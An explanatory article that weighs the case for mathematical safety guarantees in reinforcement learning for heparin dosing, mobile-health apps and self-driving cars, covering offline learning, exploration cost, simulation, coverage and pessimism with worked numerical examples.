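# Provable Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare and Autonomous Driving

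## The argument for guarantees before deployment

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program isn't given correct answers but learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. RL programs have beaten human champions at Go and in a realistic racing simulator, and researchers have also applied the method to drug doses, ventilator settings and the steering of cars. Because a mistake in medicine or driving can kill someone, many researchers argue that an RL system for a hospital or a road should have a mathematical guarantee before it is deployed.

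### A dosing decision as reinforcement learning

Heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting, is an example. Too much causes bleeding, too little leaves the patient at risk of clots, and the margin between the two is narrow. Hospital staff usually take a blood sample every four to six hours and measure the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT), the number of seconds the sample takes to clot. According to *Clinical decision making under uncertainty*, a reading between 60 and 100 seconds typically counts as therapeutic. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* covers a system by Nemati and colleagues that learned heparin doses from intensive-care records, with a high reward whenever the aPTT fell in that range.

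In RL terms, the state is the information the system has about the patient when it makes a decision, such as the latest aPTT and body weight. The action is the infusion rate. The reward is a number that scores the result, say 1 if the next aPTT reading falls in range and 0 otherwise. The next state is the patient's information six hours later, including the new reading, and the cycle repeats.

A policy is the rule that maps the state to an action. "Raise the rate by a tenth whenever the aPTT is below 60" would be a very simple one. The value of a policy is the total reward that it can expect to collect from a given state, usually with later rewards counting for less:

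V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E means the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9. A large first dose that brings the next reading into range but overshoots on the two after it earns a total of 1 over those three readings. A gentler dose that misses the first reading but hits the next two earns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The gentler policy therefore has the higher value, although it starts worse. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe discounting as a soft form of planning over 1/(1 − γ) decisions. With γ at 0.9 and a test every six hours, that is ten decisions, or two and a half days.

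The standard mathematical model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A state containing only the latest aPTT would not satisfy this assumption, because a patient whose reading is rising may respond differently from one whose reading is falling. Designers can add more of the patient's history to the state, though only what was recorded. Gazi and colleagues point out that a state containing the entire history always satisfies the assumption, but it may be far too large to work with.

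In ordinary, or online, RL, the system learns what an unfamiliar dose does by giving it. Taking actions with uncertain effects in order to learn about them is called exploration. Offline RL instead learns a policy from a fixed set of past records, without any new trials. Researchers use the term "behaviour policy" for whoever or whatever chose the actions in those records, which means the clinicians for heparin records and usually human drivers for driving records.

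### The argument in six premises

The case for guarantees runs as follows.

1. RL improves by trying actions whose effects it does not yet know.
2. In hospitals and in traffic, such trials can injure people.
3. RL for these settings should therefore learn from existing records.
4. A policy learned from records can look good and be bad, in ways that the records hide.
5. Testing the policy afterwards is too slow or too costly to catch this.
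6. A proof should therefore bound the harm before anyone deploys the policy.

The argument has no single author. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) gave the first four premises their familiar form in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a widely cited tutorial. They wrote that even a fully trained policy is a difficult prospect for clinicians and that treating patients with a half-trained one "would be out of the question", so learning from treatment histories might be the only viable path. They made the same case for self-driving cars, where an exploring system can endanger its passengers. The demand for a guarantee is older. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) had already proposed, in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, that the designer of a learning algorithm, not its user, should be responsible for limiting the probability of harm.

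Shao's Oxford thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), links trials that are "costly, dangerous, or infeasible" to the use of fixed datasets, and then to provable guarantees. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) holds that nobody should deploy a policy learned from hospital records without certifying, with quantified confidence, that it improves on the status quo. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the mathematics a textbook treatment, including a chapter on offline RL.

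### How well the premises hold

RL learns by trial, and the number of trials it needs is a problem. Driving policies need millions of interactions, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026). Theory gives similar magnitudes even for small problems. Steier reports that, in the hardest cases, the number of episodes needed to learn a policy whose value is within ε of the best grows as SAH³/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of decisions in an episode. A crude heparin problem might have 50 patient states, 5 infusion rates and 12 decisions over three days. By this formula, learning a policy within one in-range reading of the best (ε = 1) would take 50 × 5 × 12³ = 432,000 patients, before constants and logarithmic factors. Most real problems have structure that reduces this number, but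 a hospital could not experiment on anything near this scale.

The second premise, that trials can injure, holds for some actions but not others. Gazi and colleagues list several recent clinical trials in which RL learned online while personalising health support in daily life, for example by choosing when to send phone notifications. The main danger there is that people find the messages a burden and delete the app. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, bases the distinction on reversibility. A low-stakes message can support cautious online learning, while a drug or a device may require prior evidence and close oversight. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, an offline-RL paper of 2026, goes further than this evidence allows by claiming that trial and error has made RL "effectively useless" for surgery, driving and sepsis care (sepsis is a life-threatening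 reaction to infection). Yet Levine and colleagues themselves cite a car that learned by RL to follow a real road, while a human intervened when it broke a safety constraint.

The danger of trials does not make records the only alternative, contrary to the third premise, because a program can also learn in simulation. The champion racing program trained entirely in simulation and then raced without learning anything further. Most RL for driving also relies on simulators, whose main weakness is that they differ from real roads. Levine and colleagues took the popularity of simulators as a sign that offline methods were deficient, since there would be much less need to build virtual worlds by hand if learning from records worked well. For heparin the choice is narrower, since a simulator is only as good as its model of how patients respond.

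The fourth premise has the strongest support, and none of these authors rejects it. Part of the reason is distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. A policy can improve on clinicians only by doing something they did not do, and the records hold the least evidence about those actions. The learner may then give an untried dose a very high value because no data contradict it. One trial would correct this mistake in online learning, but in offline learning it goes uncorrected until a patient receives the dose.

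The other part is confounding, in which something affects both the action and the outcome. In Shao's example, airline prices and sales both surge in the holidays, so a learner with no information about holidays may infer that higher prices sell more tickets. Levine and colleagues note that because doctors do not prescribe drugs to healthy people, a naive learner could infer that any drug may cause death. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes a subtler case. Clinicians withdraw treatment when they move a dying patient to comfort care, and if the records omit that context, a policy may learn to withdraw treatment from patients who could recover. More data of the same kind would not remove these errors. Zhao therefore warns that a good score on a historical dataset is no evidence that a policy will improve care.

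In driving, the fifth premise rests on the rarity of fatal crashes. Human drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without one, so a shorter clean record cannot show with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. The exact distance depends on the assumed human rate. *Certified Control* (2021) puts it at 275 million miles, compared with the 20 million that the robotaxi company Waymo claimed at the time. Changing the software invalidates the evidence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) arrives at only 30 million miles from different assumptions but still treats statistical validation as infeasible. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that there are many kinds of rare event. If each kind occurs once in 100 million miles, testing will miss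 many of them, but together they will occur much more often than that once the cars are in service.

The same premise is much weaker in medicine. Out-of-range heparin readings are common, so a trial of ordinary size could detect a difference between two dosing policies, and hospitals already know how to run trials. Zhao's survey treats prospective testing as the normal route to deployment. Testing starts with silent use, in which the system makes recommendations that do not affect care, and ends with controlled studies. Researchers have chosen to run few such studies so far, but that does not show that the studies are impractical, as the premise requires.

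### Four things called a guarantee

The last premise calls for a proof, but a proof of what? Researchers use the word "guarantee" for at least four different statements, each of which holds only under its listed assumptions:

- Closeness to the best policy: the learned policy will very probably score almost as well as the best policy there is.
- Improvement on current practice: with a stated confidence, such as 95%, the new policy will do no worse than what people do now.
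- A limit on average harm: over many patients or trips, the average amount of harm will stay below a set level.
- A rule never broken: the system will never take an action that breaks a stated safety rule.

The guarantee that theorists study most is PAC ("probably approximately correct"). An algorithm is PAC if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best policy's. Value is average reward, so a heparin policy could come within 1% of the best and still give a dangerous dose to one rare kind of patient. The best policy is also best only according to the chosen reward function.

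A guarantee of improvement on current practice is closer to what a hospital would want. Thomas and colleagues let the user define a measure of harm and require the algorithm to satisfy Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g is the increase in expected harm over the current policy. The algorithm can return the current policy when the data do not justify a change. The team tested this on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the policy set the insulin dose before meals and the harm was hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made hypoglycaemia more common, even though its reward function penalised hypoglycaemia. The new algorithm never did so in 200 simulated trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. These data came from a simulator with a known starting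 policy. Hospital records are a harder case because clinicians act on information that nobody recorded.

A limit on average harm does not restrict how the harm is distributed. Suppose a dosing system is allowed to leave patients over-anticoagulated for an average of six minutes each. It meets the limit if every patient spends six minutes in that condition, or if one patient in a hundred spends ten hours and the rest spend none. *SB-TRPO* (2025) rejects such limits where violations must never happen, and Zhao has the same concern about rare but severe events in clinical use.

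In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) want systems never to break certain rules, during training as well as in use. One way to enforce these rules is a shield, which replaces any action it cannot verify as safe. Thomas and colleagues wrote that it is in general impossible to guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur. The two positions are compatible, because Thomas and colleagues start from data alone, while Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the system and its surroundings. Guarantees that require such a model probably suit driving better than dosing, because engineers can put bounds on how a car brakes, while patients vary a great deal in their response to heparin.

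In 2020, Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial conditions on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. Theorists have since found some, which depend on coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states and actions that the new policy would produce. Chen and colleagues report that the minimum amount of data needed is now known for several major classes of MDP with finitely many states and actions, but that many other important settings remain far from resolved. Steier supports the demand for guarantees but warns that a bound proved for linear models can give "misleading confidence" when applied to arbitrary deep-network features.

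Zhao objects more directly to the last premise. Offline algorithms that stay close to the data extrapolate less, but they cannot recover a causal effect that the records do not identify. Zhao denies that staying close to the data amounts to "a certificate of clinical safety". Zhao still considers formal methods useful starting points, but their guarantees depend on the chosen state, measure of harm and model of uncertainty, and a policy with such a guarantee must still be tested prospectively.

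## The cost of learning by trial, and where it is acceptable

### Why a learner must sometimes choose the worse action

Even the best learning algorithm has to take some actions that turn out worse than the alternative. Suppose a hospital can start patients on either of two heparin doses. The standard dose has brought 60 of 100 patients into the target range, and a new dose has brought one of three. A program that always picked the dose with the better record would never use the new one again. Yet a dose that works for 80% of patients has about a 10% chance of starting this badly. If the new dose is that good, the program will lose 20 in-range readings per 100 patients for as long as it runs. It can avoid this only by giving the new dose to more patients. But if the new dose really works for just a third of patients, each of those trials is likely to leave a patient worse off, and nobody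 can tell the two cases apart beforehand.

Regret is the usual measure of this cost. It is the total reward expected from the best policy, minus the total expected from the learner while it learns:

Regret = E_best[R₁ + … + R_T] − E_learner[R₁ + … + R_T]

If the new dose does work for 80% of patients, and the program gives the standard dose to 150 of the first 1,000, its regret is 150 × 0.2 = 30 in-range readings. A good algorithm explores less as evidence accumulates, so its regret per patient falls towards zero, but this does not help the early patients. Gazi and colleagues warn that an algorithm with a proved limit on regret can still do very badly at first, when it has few data. They add that nobody can compute the regret of a deployed system, because nobody knows the value of the best policy.

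The PAC guarantee covers only the policy that the algorithm returns after learning, which takes at most N episodes. An episode is one patient's course of treatment or one trip, and N depends on the permitted shortfall ε and the permitted chance of failure δ. An algorithm could give a bad dose to every one of those N patients and still satisfy the definition. Steier describes a stricter version, uniform-PAC, which limits the number of episodes in which the policy falls short of the best by more than ε, for every ε at once. This also limits regret and the number of patients the learner may treat badly, though for a realistic problem the limit on patients can exceed the number a hospital will ever see.

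### How many patients learning takes

Even a single choice between two treatments can require a very large trial. Suppose 20% of patients die under the standard treatment, and researchers want to know whether a new one lowers this to 19%. By convention they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of patients they need in each arm of the trial is

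n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.81) / (0.20 − 0.19)² ≈ 24,600

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the number of deaths varies by chance. If the new treatment is one point better, about 246 people in the standard arm will die who would have lived on the new one. If it is one point worse, the trial will cause about 246 deaths. Larger effects take far fewer patients to detect, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the difference. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% takes only about 200 patients per arm.

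A policy for 12 successive decisions is much harder to learn. With two options each time, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible treatment sequences. If researchers tossed a coin at every decision, only one patient in 4,096 would follow any given sequence, and they would need about 100 million patients to get 24,600 on each. The Markov assumption greatly reduces the number needed, because it lets the learner pool all the patients who pass through the same state, however they got there. Steier's formula relies on this assumption. Its figure of 432,000 patients for the crude heparin problem allowed an error of one in-range reading in 12, or about eight percentage points. Reducing the error to one point would take 30 million patients.

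These are worst-case figures, and Gazi and colleagues consider such analyses overly conservative for many real applications. Designers can also reduce the need for data by simplifying the problem. They may pool data from people who differ, leave out less informative features, or plan fewer decisions ahead. Each simplification introduces some bias but helps the estimates stabilize sooner.

### Experiments that medicine already permits

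Medicine already allows exploration in the form of randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance to learn about them. They may do so when patients consent and experts are genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Some trials also use RL methods to shift the odds of assignment towards the treatment that has done better so far. Gazi and colleagues call these adaptive experiments a mature application of RL, although they generally involve only one decision per person.

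Equipoise restricts a learner to exploring options that experts cannot rank. Without that restriction, the algorithm would eventually test doses that every clinician knows to be dangerous, and no ethics committee would approve that. A few teams have tried learned treatment policies on patients under equipoise, but most online RL in health care so far has involved much milder actions, such as sending messages to a phone.

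Researchers in this field often begin with a micro-randomised trial, a design that Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues set out in *Micro-Randomized Trials*. It randomises each person at every decision, perhaps hundreds of times, rather than once as in an ordinary trial. Researchers can then estimate the immediate effect of a message and how that effect changes over time.

In the first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk, the app randomly chose whether to send a suggestion to each of about 40 adults at up to five moments a day for six weeks. It did not use a learning algorithm. A walking suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half hour by 24% on average. The effect was 107% at the start of the study and then declined. A few dozen people were enough to show this because the app made up to 210 decisions per person and the outcome of each was known after 30 minutes.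 A mortality trial does not have as many decisions per person or as quick an outcome.

### What happened when the algorithm learned online

The next version of HeartSteps, for users with mildly raised blood pressure, did use RL. Its designers used data from the first trial to choose the algorithm's starting assumptions and to build a simulator for testing it, as *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes. The algorithm was a form of Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. If the algorithm estimates a 70% chance that a suggestion will help, it sends one 70% of the time.

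Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, analysed data from 91 users and described the limits on the algorithm. For the first week after installation, the app sent suggestions with a fixed probability while the algorithm only collected data. After that, the algorithm set the probability, but had to keep it between 20% and 80%, and it was not allowed to send suggestions when the phone's sensors indicated that the user was probably driving. Because of the 20% minimum, the app kept sending some suggestions even when the algorithm calculated that they were almost certainly useless. Gazi and colleagues explain that the designers accepted this probable loss of reward to get better data for the next version.

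Ghosh and colleagues pointed out that a random algorithm can appear to personalise by luck, so they simulated the trial 500 times with users on whom suggestions had no effect. In the real data, the algorithm appeared to reach a consistent conclusion about whether to send suggestions for 18 of the 63 users with enough data. About 20% of the simulated trials produced a count at least as high, so that figure alone is weak evidence of learning. But for 17 of the 18 users, the conclusion favoured sending suggestions, and none of the simulated trials had as many as 17 such users. The algorithm therefore probably learned that suggestions helped many users. The test did not address whether those users walked more than they would have under a fixed schedule.

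*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of Oralytics, a similar app for tooth-brushing. The researchers gave toothbrushes with sensors to 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each person a prompt before brushing. Because 140 decisions per person is very little to learn from, the algorithm fitted one model to everyone's data and updated it each Sunday. The same kind of simulation check suggested that two of the patterns it learned were real. In one, prompts helped in the evening when people had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. In the other, prompts did not help in the morning when people had been brushing for about 100 seconds and were using the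 app. A third pattern looked convincing on a graph but was consistent with chance.

Changes during a registered trial make the results hard to replicate, so the team could not repair the algorithm as it went along and had to plan for failures in advance. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked in Oralytics and in MiWaves, an app for reducing cannabis use. Red alerts, the most serious, covered problems such as an unreasonable number of prompts and probabilities outside the set limits, neither of which occurred. Yellow alerts covered faults such as a crash of the learning algorithm, which happened twice in Oralytics. The phones then followed a backup schedule, which the system had prepared each morning for the rest of the person's 70 days. If the system could not build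 a schedule, it decided each prompt by coin toss.

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning algorithm did not receive the updated list, so one participant got the option meant for another. This and the other faults the team describes were ordinary software failures, unrelated to what the algorithm had learned. They were tolerable because the actions were mild. The same mix-up in an insulin system could kill someone. Similarly, a coin toss between two actions is a reasonable fallback only when both are harmless.

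It is still unclear whether such systems improve health. Zhao notes that they usually optimise a short-term behaviour, which may not lead to lasting health. Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis of the first Oralytics trial to later work. A randomised trial with 230 participants, listed in Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* and due to finish in September 2027, should give a more direct answer, since only half of its design includes the coaching. Researchers are also extending online RL to people with more serious illness. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial in 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients. RL will choose suggestions for about 75 of them, though these are still only suggestions to be active.

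### Learning to drive in simulation

Pedestrians cannot give informed consent to a car's experiments, so researchers do most of the exploring in simulation. The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues presented in 2025. Its driving policy learned by self-play. Copies of the same policy drove all the cars, starting with no skill and no recordings of human driving, and improved together over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres (about a billion miles). At the human rate of roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, competent drivers would have about ten fatal crashes over that distance, and a beginner that learned by crashing would have far more. Exploration on this scale would therefore be unacceptable on real roads.

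GIGAFLOW's trained policy drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). But policies trained by self-play also drove the other cars in that test, so the figure mainly shows how well such policies drive among one another. Two drivers who meet in a narrow street can avoid a crash by any rule about who goes first, provided they share it, and copies of one policy may settle on a rule that people do not follow. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. GIGAFLOW also used only synthetic maps and cars that all handled alike, as *TerraZero* (2026) points out. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports an attempt to reproduce the approach with other software,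 which did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance.

GIGAFLOW's policy also received the exact coordinates of roads and cars, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) addressed this with a simulator called Gigapixel, which draws the road from a camera's viewpoint, with plain boxes for cars and pedestrians. Running RL directly on images would have taken too much computation, so they split the training into three stages. First, they trained a "teacher" by self-play on exact coordinates. Next, they trained a "student" to drive from the simple images, with the teacher supplying the path it would have taken from each position the student reached. Finally, they retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, so that it could use real camera images.

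In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student scored 38.5 on a combined driving measure without learning from any human trajectories, while the same type of model trained on recordings of human drivers scored 35.7. This is good evidence that skills learned by self-play can transfer to a different simulator and a different type of input. Yet the student completed only about half of its routes on average. In the most extreme scenarios, where trial and error in simulation should have had its greatest advantage, it scored 21.6 against 32.5 for the model trained on human driving.

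### What the simulator leaves unsettled

A policy's value in a simulator equals its value in the real world only if the simulator correctly predicts the result of each action. Even rare errors add up over a drive. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 6,000 steps, so if the simulator gets the next state wrong once in 10,000 steps, the simulated and real drives could diverge on 1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 45%, of trips. Most of these divergences would be harmless. But researchers who want to show that fatal crashes are rarer than one in 100 million miles need to know how often divergences cause harm, and they can learn that only from real driving.

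RL makes simulator errors a greater problem because it reinforces whatever earns reward in the simulator, including behavior that exploits those errors. Designers try to prevent this by varying the simulated conditions during training, as in GIGAFLOW, so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of them. This protects against errors within the range they varied, but gives no such assurance about kinds of events they left out.

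Simulated patients are less realistic than simulated cars, because physics supplies much of the model for a car. Gazi and colleagues note that many simulators built from health data generate the next state from only the current state and action, so they cannot reproduce responses that change over time. The fading response to walking suggestions may be an example. Health researchers therefore use simulation mainly to prepare for online learning. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), for example, builds simulated HeartSteps users from a large external health dataset, then refines them with data from two completed trials to prepare for the next one.

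### A fixed exploration policy designed from old records

Researchers can also take a middle course between learning entirely from records and letting an algorithm explore freely. They can use an old dataset to design one limited experiment, run it without changes, and learn the final policy from the old and new data together. *Policy Finetuning in Reinforcement Learning via Design of Experiments using Offline Data* (2023) gives an algorithm of this kind with a proof. The exploration policy does not react to the new data as they arrive, so a hospital committee could examine the whole policy before the first patient received a dose from it.

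The algorithm first counts how often each transition, from a state and action to a next state, occurs in the records. It keeps a transition only if the count exceeds a threshold that grows roughly as H², where H is the number of decisions. For 12 heparin decisions, this is 144 before constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the records contain 500 patients in a certain state who received a certain dose, of whom 300 moved into range, 190 went slightly too high and 10 went dangerously high. The algorithm keeps the first two transitions and replaces the third with a dead end that yields no reward. It then explores this reduced model in simulation, with a bonus for actions about which it has little data, and combines the resulting policies into a random mixture, which is the exploration policy that people would run in the real world.

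The old data need only be good enough to guide exploration, and this threshold does not depend on how accurate the final policy must be. Reaching that accuracy takes an amount of new data that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. The final policy is provably close to the best policy that stays within the region the old data record well. Without any old data, the approach fails because the number of trials a fixed exploration policy needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

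The guarantee has two important gaps for a hospital. It does not cover treatments that clinicians have rarely given, which may include the best ones. It also does not prevent the algorithm from trying dangerous doses. The algorithm designs its experiment before it receives a reward function, so that the data can serve any goal chosen later, and its exploration bonus does not distinguish mild doses from dangerous ones when both are uncertain. Clinicians would have to remove the dangerous doses before the algorithm began.

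## Learning from historical data: coverage and pessimism

### What records make possible

Learning from historical records avoids the risks of exploration, because clinicians have already given the doses and drivers have already made the trips. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) cites electronic health records and recordings of human driving as abundant sources, and an algorithm can process them repeatedly without endangering another patient.

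An algorithm can also, in principle, learn a better policy than any that produced the records. Suppose two wards give heparin differently, and each patient has readings at six and twelve hours. Ward 1 gets 80% of its patients into range by six hours, but only half of those are still in range at twelve. Ward 2 gets 40% into range by six hours, and 90% of those are still in range at twelve. In both wards, half of the patients who are out of range at six hours are in range at twelve. Ward 1 then averages 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 in-range readings per patient, and ward 2 averages 0.4 + 0.66 = 1.06. A policy that starts like ward 1 and continues like ward 2 would average 0.8 + (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 1.62, although neither ward treated any patient that way.

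Researchers call this stitching, and it depends on the Markov assumption. If ward 1's larger first dose is still building up at six hours, its in-range patients may be about to overshoot, and ward 2's adjustments may not keep them in range. The figure of 1.62 would then be wrong, and no one could detect the error from the two wards' averages.

Imitation learning, the simpler alternative, ignores rewards and trains a program to predict what the clinician or driver would do. If the records contain equal numbers of patients from both wards, a perfect imitator would average 1.18 in-range readings, midway between the two wards' averages.

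Copying the behaviour policy is hard to beat when that policy is already good. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, compared copying with learning from outcomes mathematically, starting with a single choice between treatments. Suppose that each of 1,000 patients had a 60% chance of being given the best treatment. A program that picks the most common treatment, without looking at outcomes, has less than one chance in 100 million of being wrong. An algorithm that compared outcomes might need tens of thousands of patients if the treatments differed only slightly. But if patients had a 40% chance of getting the best treatment and a 60% chance of getting a worse one, the copying program would almost certainly pick the worse one, and more records would make this more certain.

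Offline RL is therefore most useful when the recorded decisions vary in quality and include the better ones often enough to show that they are better. A hospital whose specialists already dose well may gain little from it.

### Why ordinary Q-learning fails on fixed data

Q-learning is one of the standard RL algorithms. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each record contains a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. For each one, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards a target:

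target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here max means the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in the next state. The formula doesn't depend on who chose the recorded action, so it seems Q-learning could learn from anybody's data.

Taking the maximum over estimated values causes overestimation. Suppose the next state allows five infusion rates and each has a true value of 6, which corresponds to 60% of readings in range when γ is 0.9. Because the records are limited, the five estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The maximum selects the highest estimate, which will be about 6.58 on average, though no rate is worth more than 6. The algorithm then uses this figure in its target for the preceding state, where it again takes the maximum, adding a new error to the one carried over. If the same thing happens in every state, the overestimate builds up to 0.58/(1 − 0.9)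 = 5.8. The patient's state then appears to be worth 11.8, although even a patient with every reading in range would score only 10.

Value estimates have the largest errors for the actions with the fewest records, so those actions are the most likely to receive the highest estimate. Neural networks worsen this problem because they estimate a value for every possible dose, including doses that no clinician gave. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name "extrapolation error" to the unrealistic values that an algorithm assigns to combinations of state and action missing from the data. They also identified two related sources of error. The outcome frequencies in a finite sample differ from the true probabilities, and a network trained on the records becomes most accurate for the actions that are common there, which may not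 be the ones its new policy would choose.

Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can be useful in online learning because they lead the algorithm to explore and correct them. An algorithm that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot correct them this way.

### The Hopper experiments

The same paper demonstrated the failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. The researchers used DDPG, a leading algorithm at the time, which has one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. They gave it three kinds of data and did not let it try any actions itself.

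One dataset came from a million steps of deliberately erratic behaviour, meant to cover a wide range of situations, and another came from a trained expert. In the remaining test, two copies of the algorithm learned at the same time from the same growing dataset, but only one chose the actions that produced it.

In all three cases, the algorithm did much worse than the policy that had supplied the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. Given expert data, it soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it had overestimated. The side-by-side test is the most informative because both copies used the same algorithm and the same data, yet the copy that learned without acting did far worse in every trial. Poor data cannot explain that gap, so it must come from whether the learner's own choices were tried.

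As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). One network learns to propose actions similar to those in the data for the current state, another can adjust them slightly, and the algorithm picks the proposal with the highest estimated value. BCQ amounts to copying the data if it has one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes Q-learning if both are unlimited. BCQ was the only algorithm they tested that matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task, though plain copying did best on the expert data. When trained on data from a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time, BCQ did much better than the demonstrator.

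*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness on several Atari games, where the algorithms of the time did worse than the policy that generated the data. These results are now dated, because nearly all later offline algorithms include some defence against extrapolation error.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a simplified BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof requires a finite MDP in which an action always has the same result in a given state, so one record is enough to know that result. Patients do not respond to heparin that predictably, so a single good outcome after an unusual dose is weak evidence for that dose.

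### Measuring coverage

To prove anything about variable outcomes, theorists need a measure of how well the records cover a policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of the policy's decisions in which it meets state s and takes action a, with later decisions counting for less. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the records that contain the same pair. The concentrability coefficient of the policy π is the largest ratio between them:

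C^π = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all states and actions

Suppose a good policy would give the highest infusion rate to heavy patients with low readings in 10% of its decisions, but only 1% of the records show this combination. The ratio for that state-action pair is 10, so C^π is at least 10. The coefficient equals 1 when the records come from the policy itself, and it is infinite if the policy ever does something the records don't contain.

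Most early proofs assumed a limit on this coefficient for every possible policy. That assumption is unreasonable in medicine. One possible policy gives every patient ten times the normal dose, so the records would have to include a reasonable number of such overdoses, and no ethical hospital could supply that data.

Rashidinejad and colleagues needed to bound only the single-policy coefficient C*, the coefficient of the best policy. The records must therefore include good treatment, but not every kind of bad treatment. This makes the case for learning from hospital records much stronger than it was in 2020.

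The condition still fails when the best treatment is one that clinicians have never tried. C* is then infinite, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions. A hospital also cannot calculate C*, because that would require knowing the best policy. Steier recommends estimating coverage indirectly before trying to improve a policy and, if coverage is poor, deploying nothing until more data are available.

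### Pessimism in a single decision

Even when the data cover the best action well, an algorithm can choose a bad action that looks good by chance. Suppose treatment A helped 70% of 1,000 patients, while treatment B helped all four patients who received it. An algorithm that compares success rates picks B.

Pessimism replaces each success rate with a low estimate of it. A standard choice is the Hoeffding bound, which holds for any outcome between 0 and 1:

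score = success rate − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of patients who received the treatment, and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is below the score. The results below use δ = 0.05, or 95% confidence.

| Treatment | Patients | Success rate | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

A pessimistic algorithm picks A. The Hoeffding bound is rather cautious, but an exact calculation gives B a lower bound of 0.47, which leads to the same choice. Rashidinejad and colleagues also increase the penalty with the number of treatments, since more treatments mean more chances for one to have a perfect record by luck. A treatment that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four patients. If the records contain 20 such treatments, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about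 73%.

The problem remains even with more data on the common treatment. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the records contain the worse of two treatments only once. By chance, that treatment looks better at least 7.5% of the time, no matter how many records there are of the other. With the penalty, the algorithm picks the better treatment with high probability once there are enough records.

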